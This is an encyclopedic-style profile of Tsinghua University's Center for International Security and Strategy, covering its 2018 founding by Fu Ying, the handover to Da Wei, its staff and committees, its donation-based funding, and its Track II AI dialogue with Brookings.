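# The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University: founding, leadership, funding and research programs

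## How the center was founded at Tsinghua, 2018 to 2019

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a foreign-policy think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former ambassador and vice foreign minister, founded it in November 2018. Its staff study relations between the great powers, regional security and the security consequences of artificial intelligence (AI), and they write advice for Chinese officials. CISS says its job is to serve China's foreign policy and national security, and that it also does scholarly research, engages with foreign audiences and trains students. Readers outside China know it mainly as the partner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in a dialogue on AI that CISS says began in October 2019.

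That dialogue is an example of Track II diplomacy, in which experts and former officials of two countries talk unofficially and can try out ideas without committing their governments. Track I means the governments' own talks. A Track II meeting can look much like an academic workshop. According to CISS (2025), the center's present director, Da Wei, co-chaired one on 15 October 2025 with Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. The two sides discussed trade, India and international groupings of states.

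Much of a Chinese university think tank's work comes from the state. The *2019 Annual Report* of Peking University's IISS, a comparable institute, lists research under the National Social Science Fund, four ministry-level commissions, and two projects that the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), a Hong Kong foundation, commissioned and paid for. The institute also ran a monthly seminar and published a journal. Some institutes hold a formal title from a ministry. The web page heading of Fudan University's *Professor Wu Xinbo Appointed to the Distinguished Research Fellow Membership* (2020) includes the title of key cooperative institute for policy studies of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027.

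In her founding statement, which CISS published in English, Fu cited the report of the Communist Party's 18th congress in 2012, which stressed the role of think tanks, and that of the 19th in 2017, which called for "new-type" think tanks "with Chinese characteristics". She took this to mean that think tanks should help officials base decisions on expertise, consultation and law, and that they could do so only by keeping to the political direction of serving the Party, the country and the people. The Party did not call for independence from government, which many Western think tanks advertise.

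### The appointment, the date and the name

Tsinghua University appears to have announced Fu's appointment as adjunct professor and honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations about a week before the center was founded. One of the university's news lists dates the announcement 31 October 2018. Another carries the same headline under 7 November, which the center gives as its founding date, most recently in its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026).

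The center was founded in 2018. The independent directory On Think Tanks also gives that year in its entry *Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University*, and the center held a large seminar in December 2018. Some sources understandably date the founding to 2019, since the center numbered its first bulletin "2019, no. 1", the yearly brochures on its website begin with 2019, and its first international forum took place in January 2019. CISS apparently counted from that forum, since *研究成果*, a running list of its output, lists the January 2020 meeting as the second. Some lists of Fu's posts also put her Tsinghua positions under 2019.

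The center's name took about a year to settle. Fu's statement uses "Center for International Strategy and Security", and CISS still used that form in English in July 2019. The China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, a delegate page for a March 2019 conference, shortens it to "Center for Strategy and Security". The present order, which puts security first and keeps the same acronym, appears by November 2019 in *FU Ying* (2019), from Peking University's IISS. The first bulletin uses two Chinese names, 国际战略与安全研究中心 in its reports and 战略与安全研究中心, which omits the word for "international", on its last page. The shorter one became standard, so the Chinese and English names still do not match word for word.

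CISS is easy to confuse with Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations, of which Fu became honorary dean. According to CISS's *YAN Xuetong*, the scholar Yan Xuetong directed the institute, which was part of the School of Social Sciences, and edited *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*. The institute also organizes the World Peace Forum, a security conference held each July, according to Pekingnology's *Yan Xuetong on Blinken's China visit, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, etc*. The attendee list for a March 2019 symposium listed Yan as director of the institute and Fu as director of the center.

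The other is the former Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a partnership with the Carnegie Endowment. In May 2010, it co-hosted a meeting between Tsinghua scholars and newly promoted American generals and admirals (Carnegie Endowment, *Capstone and Tsinghua Debate China's Foreign Policy, Rise and Public Opinion*, 2010). Carnegie Endowment's *One Year After Sunnylands* (2014) names Tsinghua's Department of International Relations as the partner. CISS opened eight years after that meeting and later held its own talks with Carnegie.

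### Fu Ying before the center

Fu, an ethnic Mongol, was born in Inner Mongolia in 1953. When she became vice foreign minister, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) reported that she had spent three years working in a production and construction corps, a state farming organization with a military structure. She showed films to the other workers and taught herself the high-school curriculum, and in 1973 she entered the English department of a Beijing foreign-language institute.

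She joined the foreign service in 1978 and worked mainly on Asia. Her Tsinghua University biography lists a year with the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Cambodia, the embassy in the Philippines from 1998, the Foreign Ministry's Asian department from 2000, and then the embassies in Australia (2004) and Britain (2007). At the Asian department she worked on North Korea's nuclear program and helped bring about the six-party talks on it. In London she became known for arguing China's case in the British press. After protesters disrupted the Olympic torch relay in 2008, she wrote about it in the *Sunday Telegraph*. The Zhengzhou paper reported that diplomatic correspondents remembered her above all for her skill with the media.

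Biographies of Fu usually date the start of her term as vice minister to 2009, but the newspaper dated her appointment to 4 January 2010. Fu (2022) recalled in *中英关系和未来展望* that she left London at the end of that month. She was the second woman to hold the post of vice minister.

From 2013 she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and was the NPC's spokesperson at its yearly sessions. Both jobs ended in March 2018, when a new congress convened, and Zhang Yesui succeeded her in both. *Veteran diplomat becomes NPC session spokesman* (Zhang, 2018) reports his appointment as spokesman, and CGTN's *China’s top legislature approves name list of eight special committees* covers the vote on the new committee chairs and vice-chairs. Fu stayed on the committee as a vice-chair.

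Accounts of the founding often miss this change. EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, a notice about July 2018, still lists the center's founder as chairperson of the legislature's foreign-affairs committee, four months after she left that post. When CISS began, she no longer led the committee but was still one of its officers.

The date when Fu Ying gave up the vice-chair is less certain. Some lists give 2019, which is too early, because *Fu Ying* (2021), from Peking University's IISS and dated March of that year, describes her as still serving. CISS's undated biography, *FU Ying*, lists the committee post alongside the title "founding chairperson" of the center, which is similar to the title "founding director" in her March 2022 article. That article doesn't mention the committee, but neither does her byline in *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2019), from a month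 when she certainly held the post, so the omission is weak evidence that she had left. She most likely stayed until the congress's term ended in March 2023.

### What she wanted the center to do

Fu began her founding statement by writing that China's think tanks had caught up with those of other countries in number, but that a large gap in quality remained. She wrote that a good think tank on international affairs should have three qualities. First, it should be "thirst-quenching", meaning that its work should answer a need policymakers have and be realistic and specific enough to use. Second, it should speak out, especially to foreigners, because the outside world wanted information about China and was getting much that Fu considered biased or misleading. Third, it should serve. In her account, think tanks do not make decisions, but their researchers should put themselves in the position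 of those who do and keep out of the "ivory tower".

The first and third of these qualities are nearly the same demand, applied to both the product and the attitude of the people who write it. Fu had held this view for years. At a Tsinghua academic meeting in July 2013, according to GRIIS (2013), a research institute at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, she told think tanks to build good relations with policymaking bodies through practical projects, concentrate on the major problems China faced abroad, and keep their public character. Speaking to foreign audiences is not in that summary. By 2018 it was one of the three qualities, and it fits her years in London.

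The center's two missions follow the same division. One is to study the world order, the strategic balance and the security situation, and to make judgments and suggestions for national foreign policy. The other is to explain China's development ideas and policies through international exchange. A foreign expert who meets with CISS is therefore dealing with people who, as Fu openly stated, aim both to learn for the benefit of Chinese policy and to present that policy.

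She also outlined a structure in which a core staff would do its own research, a committee of well-known scholars would advise and supervise, and a joint team would bring in active researchers from Tsinghua and elsewhere for particular projects. Her list of main research interests included global order, international security governance, and "artificial intelligence and national security". AI was thus part of the program from the beginning. The September 2020 self-description in CISS's *活动预告*, two years later, repeats the list almost unchanged. Her statement does not explain why AI was included.

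Fu's activities that summer partly explain this. The seventh World Peace Forum opened at Tsinghua on 14 July 2018 with a speech by the senior foreign-policy official Yang Jiechi, who thanked the university and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (Yang 2018, *Address by H.E. Yang Jiechi*). Over the next three days, Lora Saalman of the American EastWest Institute spoke on four Chinese-language panels at the forum and a parallel academic conference. Three dealt with AI. Technical, political and economic experts debated what its spread would mean for national development plans, and Fu was among the chairs. Saalman took the presence of such figures as a sign that the discussions were more than academic.

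### The first bulletin

CISS's first bulletin, *变化中的世界与中美关系* (2019), covers two meetings from the center's first three months. It has only nine numbered pages, the last of which lists an office in Tsinghua's Mingzhai building and a free webmail address. The summaries do not attribute views to individual speakers, but the detailed attendee lists show whom Fu could bring together at short notice.

The first meeting, titled "A Changing World and China-US Relations", took place on the outskirts of Beijing on 22 and 23 December 2018. More than 40 Chinese experts and business representatives attended, and the bulletin lists 36 of them. Only four, including Fu, were affiliated with Tsinghua. The others included Jin Liqun, president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank; Yuan Peng, head of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large research body in Beijing;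 and serving officials from the finance and defense ministries. Da Wei, then at another Beijing university, also attended, as did Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Zhou Bo, who are all on CISS's current staff list.

The summary of this seminar lists technology as one of four themes but does not mention AI by name. Participants held that Chinese industry was moving into the same lines of business as American industry, and that Washington, afraid of losing its lead, was using the trade war to slow China down while starting to "decouple" in sensitive fields. They expected the pressure to fall on advanced technology, key industries and skilled people. They also thought a complete breakdown in relations very unlikely, since American companies had too much at stake in China. The English version, CISS's *Symposium on “A Changing World and China-US Relations”* (2019), also includes practical advice of the "thirst-quenching"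 kind that Fu had asked for. It recommends that China draw up detailed contingency plans for incidents in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, and that its crisis agencies coordinate better.

The second meeting, from 18 to 20 January 2019, was an international forum in Beijing on "Asia-Pacific Security: Risk and Control". CISS held it jointly with the National Institute for Global Strategy, a think tank of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that had also given academic support to the December seminar. Fu, the center's founder, was already the institute's chief expert, and the bulletin lists that title ahead of her new one at Tsinghua.

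Fourteen of the 22 Chinese participants on the list had been at the December seminar. The newcomers included Wang Jisi, who studies the United States at Peking University, and Chen Xiaogong, a former deputy commander of the air force. Seventeen foreigners came, most from American institutions, including Thomas Fingar, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, Karl Eikenberry, a former US ambassador to Afghanistan, and Elizabeth Economy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Sergey Karaganov came from Moscow.

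Here AI had a paragraph of its own, the last of five in CISS's *Overview of the International Forum on “Asia-Pacific Security”* (2019). Its argument runs as follows:

- Competition over new technology may become the main field of rivalry between China and the United States, and AI and data are the matters that most need control worldwide.
- Countries should act together to prevent wars in this century that AI or autonomous weapons bring about.
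- People are eager to develop the technology and give little serious thought to its ethics, so common rules do not yet exist.
- As the technologically leading countries drift apart, the danger grows.

The paragraph contains a case for dialogue, because the two leading countries need shared rules and their quarrel makes such rules harder to reach. It contains no proposal for what the rules should be or who should negotiate them, and it does not show whether the Americans in the room agreed.

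### The rest of 2019

The center's next meeting was a closed-door symposium on maritime security with the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, held in Boao, Hainan, on 29 and 30 March 2019. CISS's *Review of Symposium on “Asia-Pacific Maritime Security”* (2019) describes it as the first academic conference on the South China Sea to include Chinese, American and Southeast Asian scholars. This time the summary separates the national positions. For instance, the Chinese scholars objected to American naval patrols near islands that China claims, while the Americans thought a reduction in those patrols was unlikely.

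In July AI became central to the program. On 9 July 2019, CISS ran the World Peace Forum's session on AI technology and governance, with Fu, who had chaired a panel at the forum a year earlier, as moderator. According to CISS, she argued that the risks of AI cross borders and that countries should work out its governance through dialogue. Sixteen Chinese and foreign experts took part in two rounds of discussion, and they differed on military uses. Saalman, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said that AI could stabilize relations through better early warning but also destabilize them by fueling arms races. Tom Stefanick of Brookings doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security insisted that humans keep control of military decisions.

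The center also released its own study there on how young Chinese people see the risks of AI. Yu Yang, an associate professor at Tsinghua, led the project team, and two third-year engineering students presented the results. They said young people worried more about jobs, consumption and personal data than about the political and military questions the experts focused on.

By the end of 2019, the Brookings dialogue had begun and CISS had launched China Forum, its platform for foreign audiences. CISS's *China Forum Holds Year-end Summary Meeting and Communication Seminar* (2019) describes the forum's first year. Fu was by then a regular speaker on AI. On 21 November 2019, she shared a panel with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at the New Economy Forum in Beijing. She said that superintelligent AI was still far off, but that machines had already overtaken people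 in some narrow fields and the number of such fields was growing fast. She added that China's policy was to encourage common rules.

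## The change of leadership from Fu Ying to Da Wei, and the staff

Da Wei, a specialist on American foreign policy, succeeded Fu Ying as head of CISS between 17 November and 14 December 2021. He was still deputy director when he spoke at an Indian research institute's online seminar on 17 November, according to CISS's *Da Wei at the Institute of Chinese Studies Webinar* (2021). CISS (2021) called him its director when he moderated the center's seminar on the US-hosted Summit for Democracy on 14 December. He had the same title two days later in the attendee list of CISS's *China Forum Holds 2021 Year-End Wrap-Up Meeting & Seminar on International Communication* (2021). The directory On Think Tanks could suggest a later handover because it lists Fu as leader for 2021, nobody for 2022 and Da Wei for 2023.

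Da Wei held other posts at CISS before he succeeded Fu Ying. By December 2020, two years after he attended the center's first seminar, he was an adjunct senior fellow, according to SIIS (2020), the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which held a symposium with the center that month. He joined Tsinghua in January 2021. He was deputy director by 20 March, when he chaired a session on trade at the China Development Forum, a state-sponsored conference in Beijing where Fu also spoke, according to Tsinghua University's *Professors from the School of Social Sciences are Invited to Attend*.

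Fu Ying and Da Wei both worked at the center for most of 2021. CISS reported that Da and other experts visited companies in Datong, Shanxi province, in May and discussed with local Party officials how international changes were affecting the city's economy. In July Fu took a team of eight to Bayannur in Inner Mongolia to study energy and China's targets for cutting carbon emissions. She was still chair when she opened the fifth round of the AI dialogue with Brookings on 30 October, according to CISS.

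### One Chinese title with several translations

The English titles make the succession look more complicated than it was. The Chinese title of the center's head is *zhuren* (主任), which can be translated as "director", "chair" or "head". CISS at first called Fu "director" in English, as in its attendee list for December 2018 and its *Fu Ying Attends The 6th Seminar On International Communication In Yinchuan* (2019). By late 2020 her English title had become "chairman", "chair" or "chairperson", so English readers may have been unsure who the director was when Da Wei arrived as "deputy director".

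The question hardly arises in Chinese, because a deputy director is the deputy of the *zhuren*. In March 2022, after the handover, CISS gave Fu the byline "founding *zhuren*". In a bilingual notice in February 2026, CISS gave Da Wei's title as *zhuren* and translated it as "Director". The simplest reading is that he took over her post rather than a new one beneath her.

CISS has not always followed this usage. In October 2026, almost five years after the handover, it announced that Fu had led a delegation abroad as "Director", without "founding" or "former". This is probably a translation error, since CISS gave Da Wei the same title in other notices that year. The website China-US Focus, which publishes Fu's articles, lists her as "Founding Chair".

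### Fu Ying since the handover

Fu does not appear on CISS's current staff list or on the two committees shown alongside it. In April 2022 she still chaired the Chinese side of the AI dialogue, opposite John Allen of Brookings (CISS, 2022). At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, Da Wei gave remarks as the center's director alongside Colin Kahl, a former US official, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

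Much of Fu's recent activity has been at large international meetings. In February 2025 she led a group of Chinese scholars to the AI Action Summit in Paris and spoke there on AI safety and governance. Days later she attended the Munich Security Conference, which she wrote about on China-US Focus, and she returned in 2026. According to *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, she found US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's speech far more courteous than Vice President JD Vance's a year earlier, but thought its message to Europe was essentially the same.

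In October 2026, Fu led the whole Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly in Reykjavík, a conference with more than 2,500 participants from over 70 countries. CISS still presents Fu, a former vice minister, as part of the center, although Da Wei is formally responsible for running it.

### Da Wei's career

Unlike Fu, who came to the center from diplomacy, Da Wei had spent his career in research institutes and universities. According to ThinkInChina's *DA Wei*, he earned a first degree in Chinese literature and a master's in international relations at the University of International Relations in Beijing, and then a doctorate at CICIR, the research body where he worked for more than two decades. There he ran the president's office and represented the institution in Washington before directing its Institute of American Studies from 2013 to 2017.

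He left CICIR in 2017 and was assistant president of the University of International Relations until 2020. According to ChinaFile's *Da Wei*, he was also dean of the university's department of international politics while serving as an adjunct senior fellow at the Tsinghua center. Some profiles of him are out of date. ChinaFile's, last updated in April 2025, describes his former university post as current, and an undated one from Peking University lists him as deputy director of CISS.

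According to his Tsinghua University profile, Da Wei has written "hundreds of policy papers" for the Chinese government and dozens of academic articles. CISS's *DA Wei* lists him as a visiting scholar at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in 2006 and 2007, at Johns Hopkins University in 2008 and 2009, and at Stanford in 2024. He is a vice president of the Chinese Association of American Studies.

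Because of this background, Da Wei also takes part in unofficial diplomacy outside the center's own meetings. In February 2026 he went to New York for a senior Track II dialogue that the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held with an American team led by Evan Greenberg of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. CISS names seven delegates who traveled with the institute's president, and all but Da Wei were former senior officials, including a former deputy governor of the central bank.

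### His views on the United States

Da Wei spoke often about the United States in 2026. He said several times that its relationship with China stays stable when each side accepts that it cannot easily overpower the other or do without it.

He set this out most fully in a March interview with The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, which appeared in English as Pekingnology's *Da Wei* (2026). He thought President Trump was relatively neutral towards China and open to deals, and that meetings between the two presidents mattered more than usual because leaders now shape foreign policy so personally. But he did not think China could rely on this, because a president's team and institutions constrain him and policies tend to outlast the people who made them. His example was the tariffs of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration kept and added to.

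He argued that stability must therefore rest on strength, especially China's own. Since China already has considerable military power, he emphasized economic growth and technology. Progress in these areas would convince Washington that it could not gain overwhelming superiority and would have to accept coexistence.

This argument is weakest in assuming that Chinese progress will lead to American acceptance. An American official might look at the same progress and conclude that the United States should tighten its controls while it still can. Participants in the center's first seminar had described Washington as reacting in much this way in 2018. He would presumably answer that such attempts have since proved too expensive, as he told Yicai Global in *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says* in November 2026. He said that both governments had recognized the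 high cost of decoupling, and that most of the decoupling that was going to happen already had. He thought the economic ties that had survived the past eight years would probably last, and that trade and investment could even grow.

He does not expect China to replace the United States as the leading power. He told a June seminar at Renmin University in Beijing that America's "global institutional hegemony" was ending and was unlikely to return (Yang, 2026, *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*). He distinguished this from a decline in American power, saying that the United States remained strong but now led more through coercion and transactions than through institutions. He said China had neither the will nor the capacity to take over the old role. In the March interview he had said that China should help improve existing bodies such as the United Nations. He had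 also acknowledged that China's record trade surplus was a problem, and he thought that a surplus as large as completely free trade would produce could not last.

Da Wei's academic work can follow official policy closely. On 14 May 2026 Xi Jinping proposed to Trump that the two countries define their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability", and Trump agreed. Da Wei and a doctoral student, Zhou Wuhua, published a 23-page article on the idea in that month's issue of the journal *Contemporary International Relations*, according to CISS's *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026). The article is a clear example of what Fu asked for in 2018, which was research that answers a need policymakers have.

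Da Wei told Yicai Global that AI is now the most important issue between the two countries. He called the competition "almost a zero-sum game" with little room for negotiation, and expected it to intensify. But he also saw risks that both governments have an interest in reducing, such as AI becoming uncontrollable or companies, terrorists or other individuals misusing it. He expected official talks to focus on these risks.

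This is a practical way to find an agenda, but the shared risks are harder to separate from the competition than it suggests. If the governments race to build more powerful systems, they may take less care to keep those systems under control, and talks limited to the shared risks would not address the race.

### The deputy directors

Da Wei has three deputies, each with another job at Tsinghua. Chen Qi is a professor in the Department of International Relations who works on China–US relations, international organizations and global governance, according to Tsinghua's faculty list. Chen was the center's secretary general in December 2021 and has since become a deputy director.

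Liu Feng, a professor in the same department, studies international relations theory and East Asian security and is vice dean of the School of Social Sciences. Zhao Kejin held the same two posts at the handover and still held them in January 2022 (CISS, 2022), so the center has had a direct link to the school's leadership under both deputies.

Xiao Qian, the deputy with the closest connection to AI, also runs the university's Office of International Affairs and is vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance, which is separate from CISS. In December 2021 Xiao gave opening remarks at a session on AI and international security that CISS organized with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. CISS (2021) reported that 11 experts from seven countries took part. They discussed whether AI would set off new arms races and how to limit that danger. Chen moderated the half of the session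 on strategic stability. In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng, an invited expert at the center, wrote on China-US Focus that cooperation in Track II dialogues could help the two countries avoid security risks. Through these three jobs, Xiao can connect the center's talks with Americans, Tsinghua's research on AI governance and the university's foreign relations.

### Researchers and office staff

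CISS's latest staff list has 25 names. Seventeen are on the research side, including the director and his deputies, and eight work in the office.

| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Director and deputy directors | 4 | Da Wei, Chen Qi, Liu Feng, Xiao Qian |
| Non-resident fellows, China Forum | 2 | Zheng Xiyuan, Zhou Bo |
| Associate research fellows | 2 | Dong Ting, Sun Chenghao |
| Assistant research fellows | 2 | Shi Yan, Song Bo |
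| Postdoctoral fellows | 3 | Jodie Wen, Wang Congyue, Xu Jialun |
| Doctoral research fellows | 4 | Huang Ying, Niu Qiyang, Zhao Xiuye, Zheng Lefeng |
| Office staff | 8 | Xu Zhengrong (office director), Guo Jia (international exchanges and China Forum), six project officers |

The permanent research staff consists of four research fellows, half the number of office staff. The center also has four leaders who divide their time with other duties, two non-resident fellows, and seven doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. The larger office staff is unsurprising for a center that spends so much of its effort on meetings and delegations.

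CISS has also relied on people who work at other institutions. At its seminars in December 2021 and January 2022, it gave the title of fellow to Diao Daming and Li Chen of Renmin University, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, Fan Jishe of the Central Party School and An Gang, an editor at *World Affairs* magazine. None of the five is on the current staff list, so the list may well understate how many people contribute to the center's research. The arrangement resembles the joint team of Tsinghua and outside researchers that Fu outlined when she founded the center.

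All five had attended the seminar of December 2018, and the center seems to have recruited from its participants. Of the four participants who are on today's list, only Chen Qi worked at Tsinghua at the time. Da Wei was at the University of International Relations, Liu Feng at Nankai University in Tianjin, and Zhou Bo at the Ministry of National Defense.

Sun Chenghao, a research associate at the start of 2022 and now an associate research fellow, is one of the center's most visible younger researchers on AI. In a June 2024 article on China-US Focus, Sun supported including a broader range of participants in the dialogue on AI. In May 2026, Sun joined 15 other early-career scholars and policy researchers in Reykjavík for a week of negotiation exercises and discussions on arms control and AI governance, according to CISS's *Sun Chenghao Attends the 2026 Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA)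 Program* (2026). That October, CISS reported, Sun gave a keynote speech in Hanoi on how China and Southeast Asian countries could cooperate on AI during the China-US rivalry.

Dong Ting has risen through the same two ranks as Sun. In July 2021 Dong visited a securities firm with a team to discuss commercial relations between China and the United States, so the center's researchers have also worked on subjects other than AI.

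Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel who in 2018 directed the Center for Security Cooperation in the defense ministry's Office for International Military Cooperation. By December 2020 he was a senior fellow at CISS, and he is now a non-resident fellow of its China Forum. His work includes explaining Chinese positions to foreign audiences. In June 2023, for example, he spoke to the American business channel CNBC about then US secretary of state Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, according to CISS.

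## University oversight and sources of money

Da Wei runs the center, but a management committee of five Tsinghua officials oversees it. CISS lists them by their university posts, and none of them is on the center's staff.

Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, heads the management committee. This links the center to the top of the university, since the president of a Chinese public university works under its Party committee. English readers can easily miss the connection. For example, the Tsinghua University Art Museum, where Xiang is vice chairman of the council, gives Xiang's university title as "Vice Chairperson of University Council" and leaves out the Party post.

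The School of Social Sciences has a senior person in each of the groups that lead CISS. Meng Tianguang is the school's Party secretary. Its dean, Wang Tianfu, sits on the center's academic committee, and its vice dean, Liu Feng, is one of Da Wei's deputies.

Two members run administrative offices. Yang Yongheng directs the office that manages the arts, humanities and social sciences at Tsinghua, and Jiang He directs the planning office for research and development. They presumably deal with the center's research projects and its place in the university's plans.

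The fifth member, Yuan Wei, is secretary-general of the Tsinghua University Education Foundation, the university's fundraising arm. Yuan's job includes signing agreements with donors. The Tanoto Foundation announced one such agreement, for a gift that paid for professorships in medicine. The university's Party secretary attended the signing. That gift was unrelated to CISS, but Yuan's seat on the committee makes sense because the center says it depends mainly on donations. Gifts to the center may well pass through the foundation, although CISS does not say so.

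CISS does not appear to have said publicly what the committee decides, such as whether it appoints the director or reviews publications. Judging by its members' jobs, the committee is better placed to supervise the center's political direction, administration and finances than the details of its research.

### The academic committee

Fu Ying planned for the academic committee to advise and supervise the center. It now has 11 members, five from Tsinghua and six from elsewhere.

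| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua |
| Yan Xuetong | Honorary dean of the Institute of International Relations, Tsinghua |
| Wang Tianfu | Dean of the School of Social Sciences, Tsinghua |
| Wang Zhenmin | Professor of constitutional law, Tsinghua |
| Liu Taoxiong | Director of the office of Tsinghua's Party committee and president |
| Wang Jisi | Founding president of Peking University's IISS |
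| Huang Renwei | Executive dean of Fudan University's Belt and Road institute |
| Fang Ning | Research fellow, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences |
| Wu Shicun | Founding president of the National Institute for South China Sea Studies |
| Zhang Tuosheng | Research fellow, China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies |
| Yao Yunzhu | Senior advisor, China Association of Military Science |

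Yao is a retired major general. According to *Yunzhu YAO*, a profile from APLN, an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear risks, she joined the People's Liberation Army in 1970, earned a doctorate at its Academy of Military Sciences and was later a visiting fellow at Harvard. Her knowledge of both the Chinese military and American academia is useful for a center that talks with Americans about AI in weapons.

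Most of the others are scholars with long experience of policy questions, but Liu Taoxiong's listed post is in the university's leadership. An earlier CISS list, which had ten names and omitted Wang Zhenmin, gave Liu's post as executive deputy director of the Party committee's publicity department. So even the academic committee includes someone from the Party's administration. The committee has no foreign members and nobody from a technology company, although AI is one of the center's main subjects.

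Committee members also contribute to the center's policy work. In December 2023, CISS invited some of them to a year-end meeting of more than 30 experts, which had policy suggestions for 2024 on its agenda.

CISS's *XU Jialun* describes Xu as a postdoctoral researcher at both the center and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), a national academy that advises the government on technology. The CISS staff list gives Xu's title as joint postdoctoral fellow of the "CAE-Tsinghua Center for International Security and Strategy", which most likely refers to a joint fellowship and not to a second center. Xu works on digital sovereignty and AI governance, among other subjects.

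### The donation model

CISS does not appear to publish a budget, financial accounts or a list of donors. The clearest public account of its money is its appeal for gifts, *Support Us*, where it describes itself as a think tank that "operates primarily with social donations". "Social" probably means from outside the government, for example from companies, foundations and individuals. The appeal names no donors and gives no sums.

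The word "primarily" allows for other income. Tsinghua houses the center and presumably pays Da Wei and his deputies for their other university jobs. If so, the university covers a good part of the center's real cost, and donations cover less than the word suggests.

Donors can pay for almost anything the center does, including salaries, office expenses, conferences, student programs and endowed chairs. They can also commission research or pay for exchanges that "amplify China's voice". In return, CISS offers them and their teams advice and training in international strategy, invitations to some of its seminars and the chance to meet leading Chinese experts. It may also name a public event or an office space after them.

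Event invitations and naming rights are common in university fundraising, but advice and commissioned research are closer to a sale. A chip company could pay for a study of technology relations with the United States and get advice from people who also write for the government. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but without a list of donors, outsiders could not tell whether a company with an interest in a study's conclusions had paid for it.

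CISS does not appear to have named any Chinese company or state research fund as a supporter. Xu's biography mentions work on national and provincial research projects, but not who paid for them or whether they were at CISS.

The comparable institute at Peking University, IISS, is more open about its funding. In its 2019 report, it thanked the Hong Kong foundation CUSEF for supporting its research and foreign exchanges over the years. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), it again included CUSEF, along with the same kinds of state funding as in 2019 and support from its own university. CISS could probably publish this kind of information too, since a Chinese university think tank is evidently able to do so.

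### The named funders

Three outside funders are on record, and all of them supported particular activities rather than the center as a whole.

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funded the AI dialogue with Brookings. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, their money allowed the two sides to meet regularly in neutral countries. Fu and Allen (2020) also named both funders as organizers of the first three rounds, alongside CISS and Brookings, in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, an article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, *Noema*.

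Berggruen's role in recent years is less clear. Colin Kahl, who led the American side, said at a January 2025 webinar that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo, and he did not mention Berggruen (transcript in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025)). Minderoo's founder, the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, then said he paid because he feared an uncontrolled arms race in AI, which he considered more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and because he wanted military AI to spare civilians and do "no harm to citizens".

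Xiao Qian, one of the center's deputy directors, said at the same event that a foundation had supported the center's AI session at the World Peace Forum in July 2019. The foundation's name is unclear in the automated transcript, but it was probably Minderoo, in which case its support for the center's work would have begun a few months before the dialogue. Neither Brookings nor CISS appears to have said how much the two foundations gave, or whether CISS received any of the money directly.

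CUSEF (2025) says it supported the center's annual forum in March 2025. The event brought more than 60 guests to Beijing from countries including the United States, Russia and Germany. CUSEF did not say how much it gave or which costs it covered.

CUSEF also runs China-US Focus, a regular outlet through which the center reaches readers of English. Fu and several of the center's researchers publish there, and the site carries CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023), an online survey of 2,661 people in mainland China. The survey's introduction does not list a funder, and its appearance on the site is not evidence that CUSEF paid for it.

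### How independent is the center?

Private money can make a think tank less dependent on the state budget, but it does not remove political direction, and CISS does not claim to be free of it. Its management committee answers to the university's Party leadership through Xiang, and in her founding statement Fu asked think tanks to serve the Party and the state. At the 2025 forum, Guo Yong, another deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee, gave the opening remarks, and Lu Kang, a vice minister of the Party's International Department, gave the keynote speech.

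The center's publications reflect this position. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by the center's AI team. In the first, Xiao wrote that China had repeatedly shown it was open to dialogue on AI safety and that Washington needed "a shift in mindset", but did not ask Beijing for a similar change.

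Not everything CISS publishes flatters official policy. The center prominently reported that 52.7 percent of respondents to its 2023 survey thought China gave too much foreign aid. Even so, it introduced the survey as part of its effort to "spread China's perspectives".

The criticism of CUSEF is sharper. In November 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), asked Columbia University to cut its ties with the foundation, which was offering to cover students' costs on a trip to China. He called CUSEF an instrument of Chinese political warfare and tied it to the "united front", the Party's system for winning over people and groups outside its own ranks. His evidence included the following points:

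- CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a central united front body, from 2005 to 2023.
- Several firms that represented CUSEF in the United States had registered as foreign agents.
- William Burns, at his 2021 hearing to become CIA director, agreed with a statement that Beijing uses nominally private groups such as CUSEF to build influence.
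- The University of Texas at Austin had refused the foundation's money.

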